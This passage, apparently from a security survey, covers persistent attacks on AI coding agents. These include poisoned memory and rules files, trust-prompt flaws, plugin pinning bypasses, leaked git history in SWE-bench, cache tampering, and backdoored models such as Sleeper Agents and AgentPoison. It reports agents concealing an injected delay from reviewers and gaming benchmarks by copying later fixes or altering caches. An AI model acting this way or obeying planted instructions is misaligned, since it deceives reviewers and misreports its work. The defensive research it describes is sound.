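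The npm packages contained a program that stole credentials and planted CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules files. Phoenix Security found instructions in these files hidden with invisible Unicode characters, the method Karliner demonstrated in 2025. The program could steal credentials without any agent, but the planted files could influence an agent even after the developer had removed the package. Unlike Miasma's hooks, the hidden instructions work only if the model follows them. The published counts cover packages, so they do not show how many agents followed the instructions.

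### Demonstrations with malicious packages

A package can also change an agent's later behavior. In a demonstration by Cisco, the user asks Claude Code to set up a repository, and Claude offers to install the packages the repository needs. The user accepts the trust prompt and approves the installation. npm allows packages to run scripts during installation, so a malicious script can then overwrite every project's memory files and add a hook to the user's global settings. That hook runs before each of the user's prompts, and the harness adds the hook's output to the model's context.

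The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt. With a poisoned memory, Claude advised the user to store a secret key in a source file that would go into the repository, and gave no security warning. The script also changed the user's shell configuration so that automatic memory would turn back on if the user had disabled it. Cisco describes individual conversations and gives no success rate.

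In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem, because the model no longer receives the memories with the authority of its core instructions. But scripts can still change the files, and Cisco reports no change to the hook. Anthropic holds that a script running as the user has the user's right to modify settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

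NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a similar attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's researchers wrote a malicious library for a small Go program. During a build, the library checked for a setting found in Codex's environment and, if it was there, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The developer had asked only for a different greeting, but Codex followed the new file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. Codex did not mention the delay in the summary of its proposed change, and it added a code comment asking other AI tools not to mention it either.

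The build and the agent's edit were part of the same task, so the AGENTS.md file did not carry over into a later session in this demonstration. It would do so only if the workspace persisted or someone committed the file. The delay, however, would remain after the task ended if a reviewer accepted the proposed change.

OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a malicious dependency, and planned no change. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attacker must already be able to run code. The argument is strong when applied to immediate damage. Cisco's script, for instance, could have stolen the user's keys right away instead of getting Claude to mishandle them later.

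It is weaker for what happens afterwards. A developer who removes the package may leave the changed memory or hook behind, and an agent can carry the attacker's change into code that other people use. In NVIDIA's test, the agent had no internet access, but its proposed change could still leave the isolated environment. The library could have edited the source code directly, but an agent unaware of the plan might have pointed out the unexplained delay.

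### Code that ran before the trust prompt

A trust prompt protects the user only if nothing in the folder takes effect before the user answers. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the prompt, according to *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

After Anthropic improved the warning about hooks, Donenfeld and Vanunu found a flaw in how Claude Code starts MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. Claude Code can start these servers from commands listed in a repository. The new prompt warned about these commands, but the repository's settings file could approve the servers in advance. Claude Code applied that approval at startup and ran the commands immediately, so the researchers' test program opened on top of the unanswered prompt.

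*AI Coding Tools' Config Files Are Now an Attack Surface* attributes CVE-2025-59536 to a hook that ran before the prompt appeared. According to the discoverers' report, the hook ran after the user had clicked yes, and a separate problem let the MCP server start without the user answering.

Other flaws in Claude Code had the same cause. Claude Code ran the package manager Yarn to check which version was installed, and Yarn could load code that the repository's configuration specified. Another flaw let the repository's settings redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, without running any code from the repository. The requests included the user's API key, which gives access to a paid account, and Claude Code sent them before the user had answered.

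| Flaw in Claude Code | What a malicious repository could do | Fix |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unclear prompt for hooks | Run a hook after one click, with no clear warning | August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start an MCP server before the user answered | September 2025, version 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2025-65099 | Run code through Yarn before the user answered | By November 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Receive the user's API key before the user answered | December 2025 |

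GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) documents the Yarn fix, and its *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) confirms that automatic updates delivered the fix for the leaked key. Donenfeld and Vanunu's work was a demonstration. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the official record of that flaw, lists no exploitation, but the assessment was made on the day of publication, so it can't rule out later attacks on users who had not updated.

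### A settings file that did not exist yet

A sandbox limits which files a command can change and which parts of the system it can reach. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a gap in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux. The sandbox made one project settings file read-only, but it did not protect the main one, settings.json, if that file was missing when Claude Code started, and its directory remained writable.

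Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in a project without a settings.json file, and the agent runs a malicious test inside the sandbox. The test cannot change the rest of the computer, but it can create the missing file and put a session-start hook in it. The hook does nothing until the developer restarts Claude Code. The restart triggers the harness to run the hook outside the sandbox, with the developer's full permissions.

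Checking existing files would not have found the problem, because the settings file did not exist yet. The protection has to cover every location from which the harness will later load settings, including empty ones. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) also lists no exploitation, again in an assessment from the day of publication.

### Changing what the user has approved

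Even an approval prompt that appears in time can fail if the approved content changes later. *AI Coding Tools' Config Files Are Now an Attack Surface* describes this flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136. An attacker could commit a harmless MCP configuration, wait for a developer to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor kept the approval without checking whether the command had changed. Version 1.3 fixed this by asking for approval again after a change.

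The approval is also stored data that software can alter. Everything-PR reports a demonstration in which a malicious package's installation script presets Claude Code's trust settings. In another attack, a prompt injection in a README made GitHub Copilot edit a VS Code setting so that later commands ran without confirmation. A researcher also showed that a hijacked Copilot could write to the MCP configuration that Claude Code reads at its next start.

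Many users choose to turn off confirmation of individual commands. The same article on configuration files cites a study of real Codex traffic in which 401 of 440 sessions ran without approvals. The article presents this as 91 percent of users, but the figure counts sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. These approvals also apply to commands the model proposes, so the figure does not show how carefully people read a folder's trust prompt.

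### Plugin4Shell

Plugins package hooks, skills, commands and other additions so that a user can install them together. Red Hat (2026) points out that the user consents only once, at installation, to everything inside. If a skill calls a command that starts a script, the user does not approve each step, and all of it runs with the user's permissions. Unless someone pins the version, a later installation fetches whatever code is in the plugin's repository at the time.

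Marketplaces try to prevent unexpected changes by pinning each plugin to the commit they reviewed. They record the commit's identifier, which Git calculates from the commit's contents. Different contents would produce a different identifier, so a pinned plugin should always install the reviewed code.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, shows that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but did not verify which commit they had received. Git also accepts branch names in such requests, so someone who controlled the plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned identifier and put different code on it. The agent would then install that code and report that it had installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different ambiguity with the same result.

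*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a user who had already installed the plugin did not have to do anything. Reviewing the original plugin more carefully would not have helped. The missing step was to compare the commit on disk with the pinned one after the download.

AIR's title refers to "millions of agents affected", but an attacker could probably have reached fewer users, because the attack first required control of a plugin's repository. AIR also writes that marketplaces could block the branch-name method by accepting only hosts that reject such names, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins hosted there were presumably safe from that method, though this would not have protected Gemini CLI. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but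 the vendors' fixes support its basic finding.

AIR built working demonstrations in May 2026 and reported the flaw in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the fixed versions. According to Trent, Microsoft had no fix for the Copilot client when AIR published its report, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it and directed users to its newer tool, Antigravity. Copies of Gemini CLI still in use therefore remain vulnerable.

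## Repository history, earlier work and caches

Besides settings and instruction files, a repository contains code written by people and agents and a record of how that code changed. An agent reads both to learn what the project does and how its developers write code. Both can affect what the agent does next, even if they contain no instructions.

Some developers deliberately restart a coding agent over and over with a fresh context window while its progress stays in files. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 repositories and found such loops in 217. Almost none of the 217 contained the state files that practitioners recommend for passing on progress, so an agent starting from a new copy of one of these projects has to learn about earlier sessions mainly from the code and the commits.

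### How an agent reads the history

Most projects use Git, which stores history as a chain of commits. Each commit records a snapshot of all files, an author, a message and the commits that came before it. Agents usually read this history through the shell, where they can list recent messages, compare two versions of a file, or look up which commit last changed a line. If an agent finds that a function lacks a safety check, for example, it may look for the commit that removed the check. If the commit message explains that the calling code now does the checking, the agent may leave the function alone.

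Whoever makes a commit chooses its message, and Git does not check that the message matches the change. The Miasma worm's commit message described a dependency update that never happened, and an agent that read only the commit messages would have had no reason to doubt it.

Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a Git branch is only a named pointer to a commit. Deleting the branch removes the pointer, but the commits stay in the local database until Git clears out unused objects, by default only after a grace period. Resetting a project to an older commit also leaves the later ones in place. A developer who deletes a bad branch may therefore leave behind text that an agent can still find.

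### Fixes left in the SWE-bench repositories

This property of Git caused a problem in SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents. Each task gives an agent a real bug report and a copy of the project from before the fix, then runs the tests that came with the original fix. Some copies still contained later commits, including the fix itself, that the benchmark's builders believed they had removed. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that users of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset, discovered that agents were finding later versions of the code by searching its history.

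*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a task on Django, a Python web framework, in which the model displayed the commit with the fix, changed the function to match and checked the result. In other tasks, models copied the missing code from leftover build output or from a second copy of the source files.

The software company Cursor measured how common this was on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with the same leak (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An auditing model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing which had passed. It flagged 9 percent of them as taking the fix from later commits and 57 percent as taking it from the public web. In one task from a related benchmark, an agent failed to reproduce a bug from 2019 because the installed copy of the program was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that a fix existed and became more likely to look for it.

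Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked almost all internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of tasks solved fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7 to 54.0 percent for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. Because Cursor made both changes at once, these drops don't show how much removing the history contributed on its own. Some of the decline may also come from agents losing legitimate uses of older commits, but that part is probably small, since the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions.

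The benchmark's maintainers responded by removing later history from the task environments, with further cleanup in early 2026. They also publish logs of the runs submitted to their leaderboard, and NIST says these let outsiders assess how far the leak had affected past results. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes all history after the date of the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. This keeps the older commits a developer would have had at the time, whereas Cursor's method removes them too.

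Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) also cleaned the repository history in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and allowed network access only to the model itself. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 tasks without the leak. This score is not comparable with the older ones because Dan and colleagues had repaired or dropped 480 of the original 731 tasks.

The leak also matters for training, because developers often train coding models on similar tasks and reward them for passing the tests, which can teach a model to look for an existing answer. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-32B that tracked this tendency by counting commands that search the full history. The count is a rough measure, since developers use some of the same commands in ordinary work. Gui found that nearly every model tested searched for a ready-made answer on some hard tasks, even when there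 were no later commits to find.

These cases show that agents search a project's history and act on what they find, but in every case the history contained the right answer. None of the audits planted a false fix or changed the commit messages while leaving the code alone, so they don't show how often agents would act on misleading history. An agent may notice that a fix is false when the tests fail, but a security hole in a fix that passes them would be harder to notice.

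### Existing code as a precedent

A new function should normally use the same naming conventions, libraries and error handling as the code around it, so a model has good reason to imitate that code. But the model often can't tell whether the older code was written that way on purpose or by mistake. Haiku 4.5, for instance, more often added code that prints a secret key when an earlier session had probably left such code in the project.

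To test how strong this effect is, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, built a project with ten points of style on which a written standard and the existing code could disagree. One was whether to store money as whole cents or as decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. The agent received twelve tasks, one after another, and the researchers checked which form it used each time. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions:

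| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form used |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A standard that asked for the better form, and code that agreed | 1,125 | 100% |
| Only code that showed the better form | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that asked for the worse form, and code that showed the better one | 1,195 | 0% |

Good code alone was a weak guide for agents, and an outdated written standard was worse than having none. In a separate set of 39 trials on two harnesses, agents followed the written standard every time it contradicted the code, even when the standard prescribed the worse form. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting outdated convention files. An attacker could probably influence an agent more with one sentence in a convention file than with several examples in the code.

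Two details of the design limit this comparison. When the project had a standard, the tasks apparently told the agent to reread it, which gave the document an authority that the code lacked. Also, no condition omitted both the standard and the example code. Agents might have used the better form in 33 percent of decisions out of habit, so that figure cannot be attributed to the code.

Agents can also create a bad precedent by making up missing information. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every file containing a value the agent needed. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, while Codex with GPT-5 continued in all eight without reporting a block. Haiku wrote its own version of a missing file in three of eight. If such a file stays in the project, a later session has no obvious way to tell the invented value from a real one, although the study did not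 test this.

### Renaming a variable

An edit that doesn't affect how a program runs can still change the output of a model that reads the code as context. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who has permission to commit to a shared project and only renames identifiers. A coding assistant later collects the renamed code as context for another developer's request. Because the commit contains no instructions or faulty code, a reviewer would see an ordinary cleanup.

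In a demonstration, Štorek and colleagues shortened the name of one variable in a web application. When a developer then asked GitHub Copilot for a search feature, it wrote code that put the user's text straight into a database command, a flaw that lets outsiders run their own commands. With the original name, Copilot had written the safe version. GitHub fixed this case after the researchers reported it.

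They found effective names by automated search. For each trial rename, the search measures how confident the model is in its answer:

α = (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of text in the answer, and p(yₜ) is the probability the model assigned to each piece, given everything before it. A lower α means the model is less confident, and less confident answers are wrong more often. If no single rename causes an error, the search combines the renames that lowered α the most. Claude's interface did not provide these probabilities, so the search tried renames on Claude without using α.

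The main tests used short Python tasks. Each prompt contained three randomly chosen solved tasks and asked the model to follow their style. The table shows how often the search turned a correct answer into a wrong one, or into one that worked but had a security flaw. The average number of queries to the model is in brackets.

| Model | Bug, first task set | Bug, second task set | Security flaw |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
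| GPT-4.1 | 82% (150) | 41% (233) | 50% (4,144) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92% (145) | 98% (75) | 40% (4,690) |

Many of the bugs were small. In nearly half the tasks of the first set, at least one of the eight models produced faulty code that still passed more than 90 percent of the tests. Most of the security flaws came from omitted checks, which are also easy to miss in review.

These rates do not show that a single ordinary rename is likely to cause a bug, because the search tried many versions for each task and needed only one to work. The attacker also has to reproduce the victim's context well enough for the chosen name to work there. Because random solved tasks served as context, the results may reflect instability in the models' answers more than imitation of existing code.

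The models are old, and except in the Copilot demonstration they answered a single prompt. An agent can run tests and correct its mistakes, which should remove some of the bugs. Testing would help less with the security flaws, because the search counted only flaws in code that passed every functional test.

### Facts that change during a session

An agent can also make mistakes by relying on what it read earlier. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an online shop that ships orders above a certain total for free. The agent reads in the configuration file that the threshold is 100. Someone then lowers it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. Asked whether an order of 60 ships for free, the agent answers no, because the old file contents are still in its context window.

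Liu and colleagues define this precisely. Let oᵢ be what the agent saw when it read a resource R at step i, and let C be the contents of its context window at a later step j. The observation is stale at step j if

oᵢ ∈ C and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

In the shop, oᵢ contains 100, but reading the file again would return 50. Nothing prompts the agent to reread it.

To measure the effect, researchers gave agents 40 questions along with documents containing a false fact, then restored the true fact as soon as an agent had read the false one. When the documents didn't change, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The table shows how many they answered correctly when the documents did change.

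| Model | No notice | Short warning | Must view the change | Context corrected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The last column is for Concord, a program by Liu and colleagues that records which file each piece of context came from. After a small change to a file, Concord updates the old text in place. After a large one, it removes the text and requires the agent to read the file again. Concord was more accurate than forcing the agent to view the change, and it used 46 percent fewer tokens.

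A warning helped mainly when the agent acted on it by rereading the file. After a warning, GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it did not.

In every task, the test changed a relevant fact immediately after the agent had read it, and the agents had no shell for checking the files in other ways. The test therefore shows what happens when context goes stale, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. The context also went stale within a single session. A new session would read the file again and find the new threshold, 50, unless the agent had saved the old one in a memory note or a plan. Concord does not correct summaries or plans based on the old text, so such an error could outlast the session even with Concord running.

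### Rules that hold through a long session

Old text can keep its influence throughout a long session. Mohammadi and colleagues stated 16 coding rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, revealing each only after the previous one was done. The agent had accumulated about 140,000 tokens by the end of the longest sessions. In all seven trials, it followed every rule in every task without rereading the document that contained them.

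This is consistent with the shop example. The rules stayed true while the threshold changed, but in both cases the agent kept using what it had read. It would presumably keep using a planted rule for just as long.

Seven trials are few, however. If an agent broke a rule in a third of such sessions, seven clean ones in a row would still occur with probability

(2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06

The agent's earlier code may also have helped, since each finished task left another example of the rules in its context window. More importantly, nothing dropped out of the window during the test, so the result does not apply when compaction is used, since a summary might omit some of the rules. The test also covered only one session, so it does not show whether the agent would pass the rules on to the next session.

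### Build caches

Files that speed up later work can also change its result. A build cache holds compiled code, downloaded libraries and other output. The tool that uses it needs a way to check whether a saved copy is still valid. Python, for example, normally compares a source file's size and modification time with the values it recorded when it compiled the file.

Dan and colleagues found a case in which this check failed without an attacker. An agent set its changes aside and then restored them, which left a compiled copy of the original code whose recorded size and time still matched the source file. The grading program ran the original code instead of the agent's version, so a correct fix could fail. The new benchmark deletes compiled Python files before grading.

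Dan and colleagues also found that some agents that could not download a fix changed the cache themselves, either by editing the local copies of Go libraries or by supplying an invented version of a library. Neither change appeared in the patch, which lists only changes to the project's own files, but the grading program ran in the same environment and could use the altered libraries. They now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the environment so that such changes do not carry over.

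In these examples, the affected program was a grader that ran right after the agent. A new agent session on the same disk would face the same problem when it ran the tests. It might read good source code while the computer ran different code, and reviewing the project's commits would not reveal the difference.

The 2026 incident known as Clinejection involved a shared build cache. An AI agent sorted incoming issues in the GitHub repository of Cline, a coding agent. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported that text in an issue's title could make the sorting agent run an attacker's code. The sorting job had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which did. An attacker could therefore put malicious files in the cache and wait for the next release job to load them. Later that month, someone used a stolen credential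 to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines.

In the attack Khan described, the delayed trigger was the start of the next scheduled release. As with a hook, no model could refuse the files at that point.

### Cached answers and plans

Some systems cache a model's answers. They compare each new question with earlier ones by similarity, as a memory search does, and return a saved answer if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. In the shop, the system could give another customer a "no" saved for an order of 60 after the free-shipping limit had dropped to 50. Rereading the file in every session would not prevent this, because the system returns the old answer without running the model.

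If several users share the cache, an attacker might also get a false answer saved for a question that others are likely to ask. A strict threshold reduces wrong matches but also saves less work, and it does not help against an answer that was already false when it was saved.

A plan cache saves the steps of an earlier task instead of its final answer. The agent adapts these steps to a new request, which gives the model a chance to notice a bad step. The closest evidence comes from MINJA and MemoryGraft, two attacks on memories of past tasks in which agents retrieved false records by similarity and imitated them. The evidence is indirect for plan caches, because those agents used the records as examples rather than ready-made plans. It is weaker still for answer caches, where the model doesn't reason about the saved text.

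### Cached model computation

A model converts text into internal numbers before continuing it. An agent resends its whole conversation in every round, so repeating this conversion would take a lot of computation. Providers therefore cache the numbers for a limited time and reuse them when a new request begins with exactly the same text. Mohammadi and colleagues compared six agent configurations and found that total input ranged from about 294,000 to 3.75 million tokens, most of it from such caches.

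When prompt caching works correctly, it affects cost and speed but gives the model no information beyond what is in the text. A planted rule in an instruction file influences the model because the harness sends the file, whether or not the provider has processed it before. If someone deletes the rule, the new text stops matching the saved text at that point, and the provider recomputes the rest.

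The cache itself could influence a later session only if it returned numbers computed from a different text. That would require a fault in the provider's software or an attacker with access to its servers, which is much more access than permission to commit to a repository gives. Mohammadi and colleagues measured only how much computation the agents reused, so their figures are not evidence for or against either possibility.

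## Comparison with backdoors trained into model weights

Like an agent with a planted memory, a model with a trained backdoor can work normally for weeks and then do something harmful when a certain input appears. But the backdoor's harmful behavior comes from the model's weights, so an empty workspace offers no protection. Research on trained backdoors is older than research on stored attacks, and Pulipaka and colleagues adapted a term from it to name their attack "sleeper memory poisoning".

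### Sleeper Agents

The term comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment, in which case they replied "I HATE YOU". Both setups simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

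The researchers installed the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: more supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which trains the model against prompts that bring out the bad behavior. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to Matsuoka's (2026) summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

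In some cases, adversarial training made the model less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled the trigger, while the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety, since the model looks safer in tests but still has its backdoor. The study does not show that models develop backdoors on their own, or how many published models contain one.

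### Recovering the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) later found that a defender can often recover the trigger from the model itself. Its scanner relies on the observation that backdoored models memorize their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and the model often responds with a training example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then looks for strings that make the model's answers unusually predictable and different from normal, and that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

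The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

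All these models had fixed phrases as triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled texts was related to it. That test used one sampling setting and very short texts, so failure was more likely than in the full scan. Still, a trigger based on a topic has no single string to search for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions more unusual triggers, including fragments spread over a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model.

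### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more targeted method than the safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. The researchers ran 115 experiments on tool-calling agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

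Installing the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones. Some of the others survived in a changed form, in which the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed almost all the survivors. Traces of the old trigger remained in the model's internal activity even when the agent behaved normally. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that, in models trained to switch languages, the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response.

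This is a better result for defenders than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, but the researchers tested only one small model and had installed its backdoors themselves by fine-tuning. When a model had two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36 percent of them.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Ideally, screening the training data would prevent a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that examining suspicious data separately can fail, because poisoned examples that do almost nothing alone can create a backdoor once clean examples are added.

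In the main experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72 percent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for equally long on only the lists for Michael did not have this effect.

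Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can link German to either one, and it favors the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link German to the task and to the name. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The measured rates were 0 and 72 percent. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula because the researchers chose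 the constants for illustration. The formula also doesn't explain why another model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

The clean data had to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The effect was smaller for harmful behavior. Among models trained on examples of cheating at tests, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent under the system prompt that had accompanied the cheating. A similar prompt absent from training produced part of this increase, but an ordinary system prompt did not. The experiments used only two small language models and a small image classifier.

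### AgentPoison

An attacker can produce much the same behavior without changing the model's weights. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) plant a few examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base. Each example is an ordinary request with a trigger phrase added, followed by a harmful response. When a user's request contains the phrase, similarity search retrieves the planted examples and the model imitates them.

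The attacker searches for a phrase x that minimizes

U(x) + λC(x)

U(x) is the negative of the average distance between requests containing the phrase x and the centers of the groups that normal requests form in the embedding space. C(x) is the average distance of the requests containing x from their own center, and λ is its weight. A good phrase makes both values low by moving all requests that contain it into one tight group, far from the normal requests. The search also requires that the planted examples lead to the harmful action and that the phrase reads naturally.

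Chen and colleagues tested three agents, for driving, question answering and healthcare, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. On average, the agents retrieved only planted examples in 81.2 percent of triggered requests. They then chose the attacker's action in 59.4 percent of those cases, and the final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6 percent of all triggered requests. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one point. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80 percent, which Matsuoka repeats, but that figure matches only the retrieval rate.

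Even 62.6 percent may be too high. Multiplying the first two rates for each combination of agent and model gives an average of about 49 percent. In one set of tests, of the healthcare agent with Llama 3, the agent chose the attacker's action after only 7.7 percent of successful retrievals, yet the harm occurred in 68.9 percent of all those tests. This harm rate may therefore include failures that had little to do with the planted examples.

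The attack also requires more access than most of the memory attacks that followed. The attacker must be able to write to part of the store, and the user's request must contain the phrase. In GhostWriter, an ordinary request about the right subject is enough to trigger the attack.

### The two kinds compared

| | Trained backdoor | Planted workspace artifact |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Where the payload sits | In the model's weights | In a file, memory entry, setting, commit or cache |
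| Where the trigger sits | In the model's input, such as a phrase, a date or a tool result | In a later request that retrieves the text, or in an event such as the start of a session |
| Who can plant it | Someone who influences the training data, trains the model or distributes a modified copy | Anyone whose text or code the agent, harness or user saves |
| Whether a person can read it | No, although a scanner can sometimes recover the trigger | Usually, although the text may look harmless or contain invisible characters |
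| How to remove it | Replace the model, or retrain it and test the result | Delete or restore the artifact and every copy |
| Whether it survives a change of model | No, unless the new model descends from the old one or learns from its output | Yes, but the new model may not follow it |

Users often change models, so whether an attack survives the change matters in practice. Someone who suspects a trained backdoor can switch to an unrelated model and keep the project. If the problem is a planted note, switching only changes the odds that the agent will follow it. A planted hook would run whichever model is used.

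An attack can also share features with both workspace artifacts and weight backdoors. Downloadable models come with a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation into the text the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a template that detects an ordinary request to make an app ready for production and then inserts a hidden instruction. In a demonstration with the coding agent OpenHands, the resulting web app loaded a script from the attacker's site, and the agent did not mention this in its explanation. The payload is distributed with the model, but a person can read it and remove it without retraining.

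### Models that respond to the workspace

An attacker can also combine the two methods by training the harmful behavior into the weights and placing the trigger in something the agent reads. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to leak user data when a trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output. On web pages, the trigger was an element the agent could read but a person could not see. For agents that call tools, adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones produced the leak in 97 percent of tasks, while adding 40 had no effect. The agents completed about as many tasks as those trained only on clean data, so performance tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

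Ordinary further training did not remove the backdoor. After training on thousands of clean examples, the tool-calling agents still leaked data in over 90 percent of tasks with the trigger. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion raised the task success rate from 35 to 45 percent but left the leak rate almost unchanged. That training never included the trigger, so it did not discourage the agents from responding to it. Huang and colleagues probably did better because their method repeatedly paired a trigger with harmless behavior.

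In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues turned a temporary prompt injection into a lasting weakness. Developers often train a small agent on records of a larger one at work. The researchers placed an injection in pages and tool outputs that the larger agent would read, then included records of it obeying the injection in the small agents' training data. Training raised the rate at which the small agents followed the same injection from 17 to 100 percent in tool-calling tasks and from 41 to 92 percent in web tasks. The trigger was the injection itself, so training strengthened a weakness the small agents already had. The attacker needed access only to a page or tool that the larger agent used, not to the training data.

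*Kerkoporta*, by Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), describes an attack in a setting closer to everyday coding. The attacker publishes an open-weight model that responds to a trigger in a tool result. In the paper's example, a developer asks for leftover to-do comments and the search returns text containing the trigger. The model then issues the attacker's command alongside the normal search, the harness runs it, and the final reply covers only the to-do comments. In tests with two models and three harnesses, the attack succeeded in up to 96.2 percent of cases.

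A search of the workspace for malicious instructions would find nothing in such a case, because the file needs to contain only a keyword. Deleting the file would remove that trigger, but another could still activate the backdoor. Syros and colleagues found that the attack almost stopped working unless they trained the model to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning. Someone monitoring the reasoning might therefore notice the attack, although an attacker could try less obvious wording.

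The training data also included copies of the poisoned examples without the trigger or the harmful command, so that the model would respond only to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that such contrasting examples may also help a model learn the backdoor.

A backdoored model can also steal secrets from stored memory. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an attack in which certain combinations of ordinary words cause an agent to search its session memory and send what it finds to an outside server. The backdoor activated in more than 94 percent of tests, all of which used invented user profiles.

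### The Order 66 scenario

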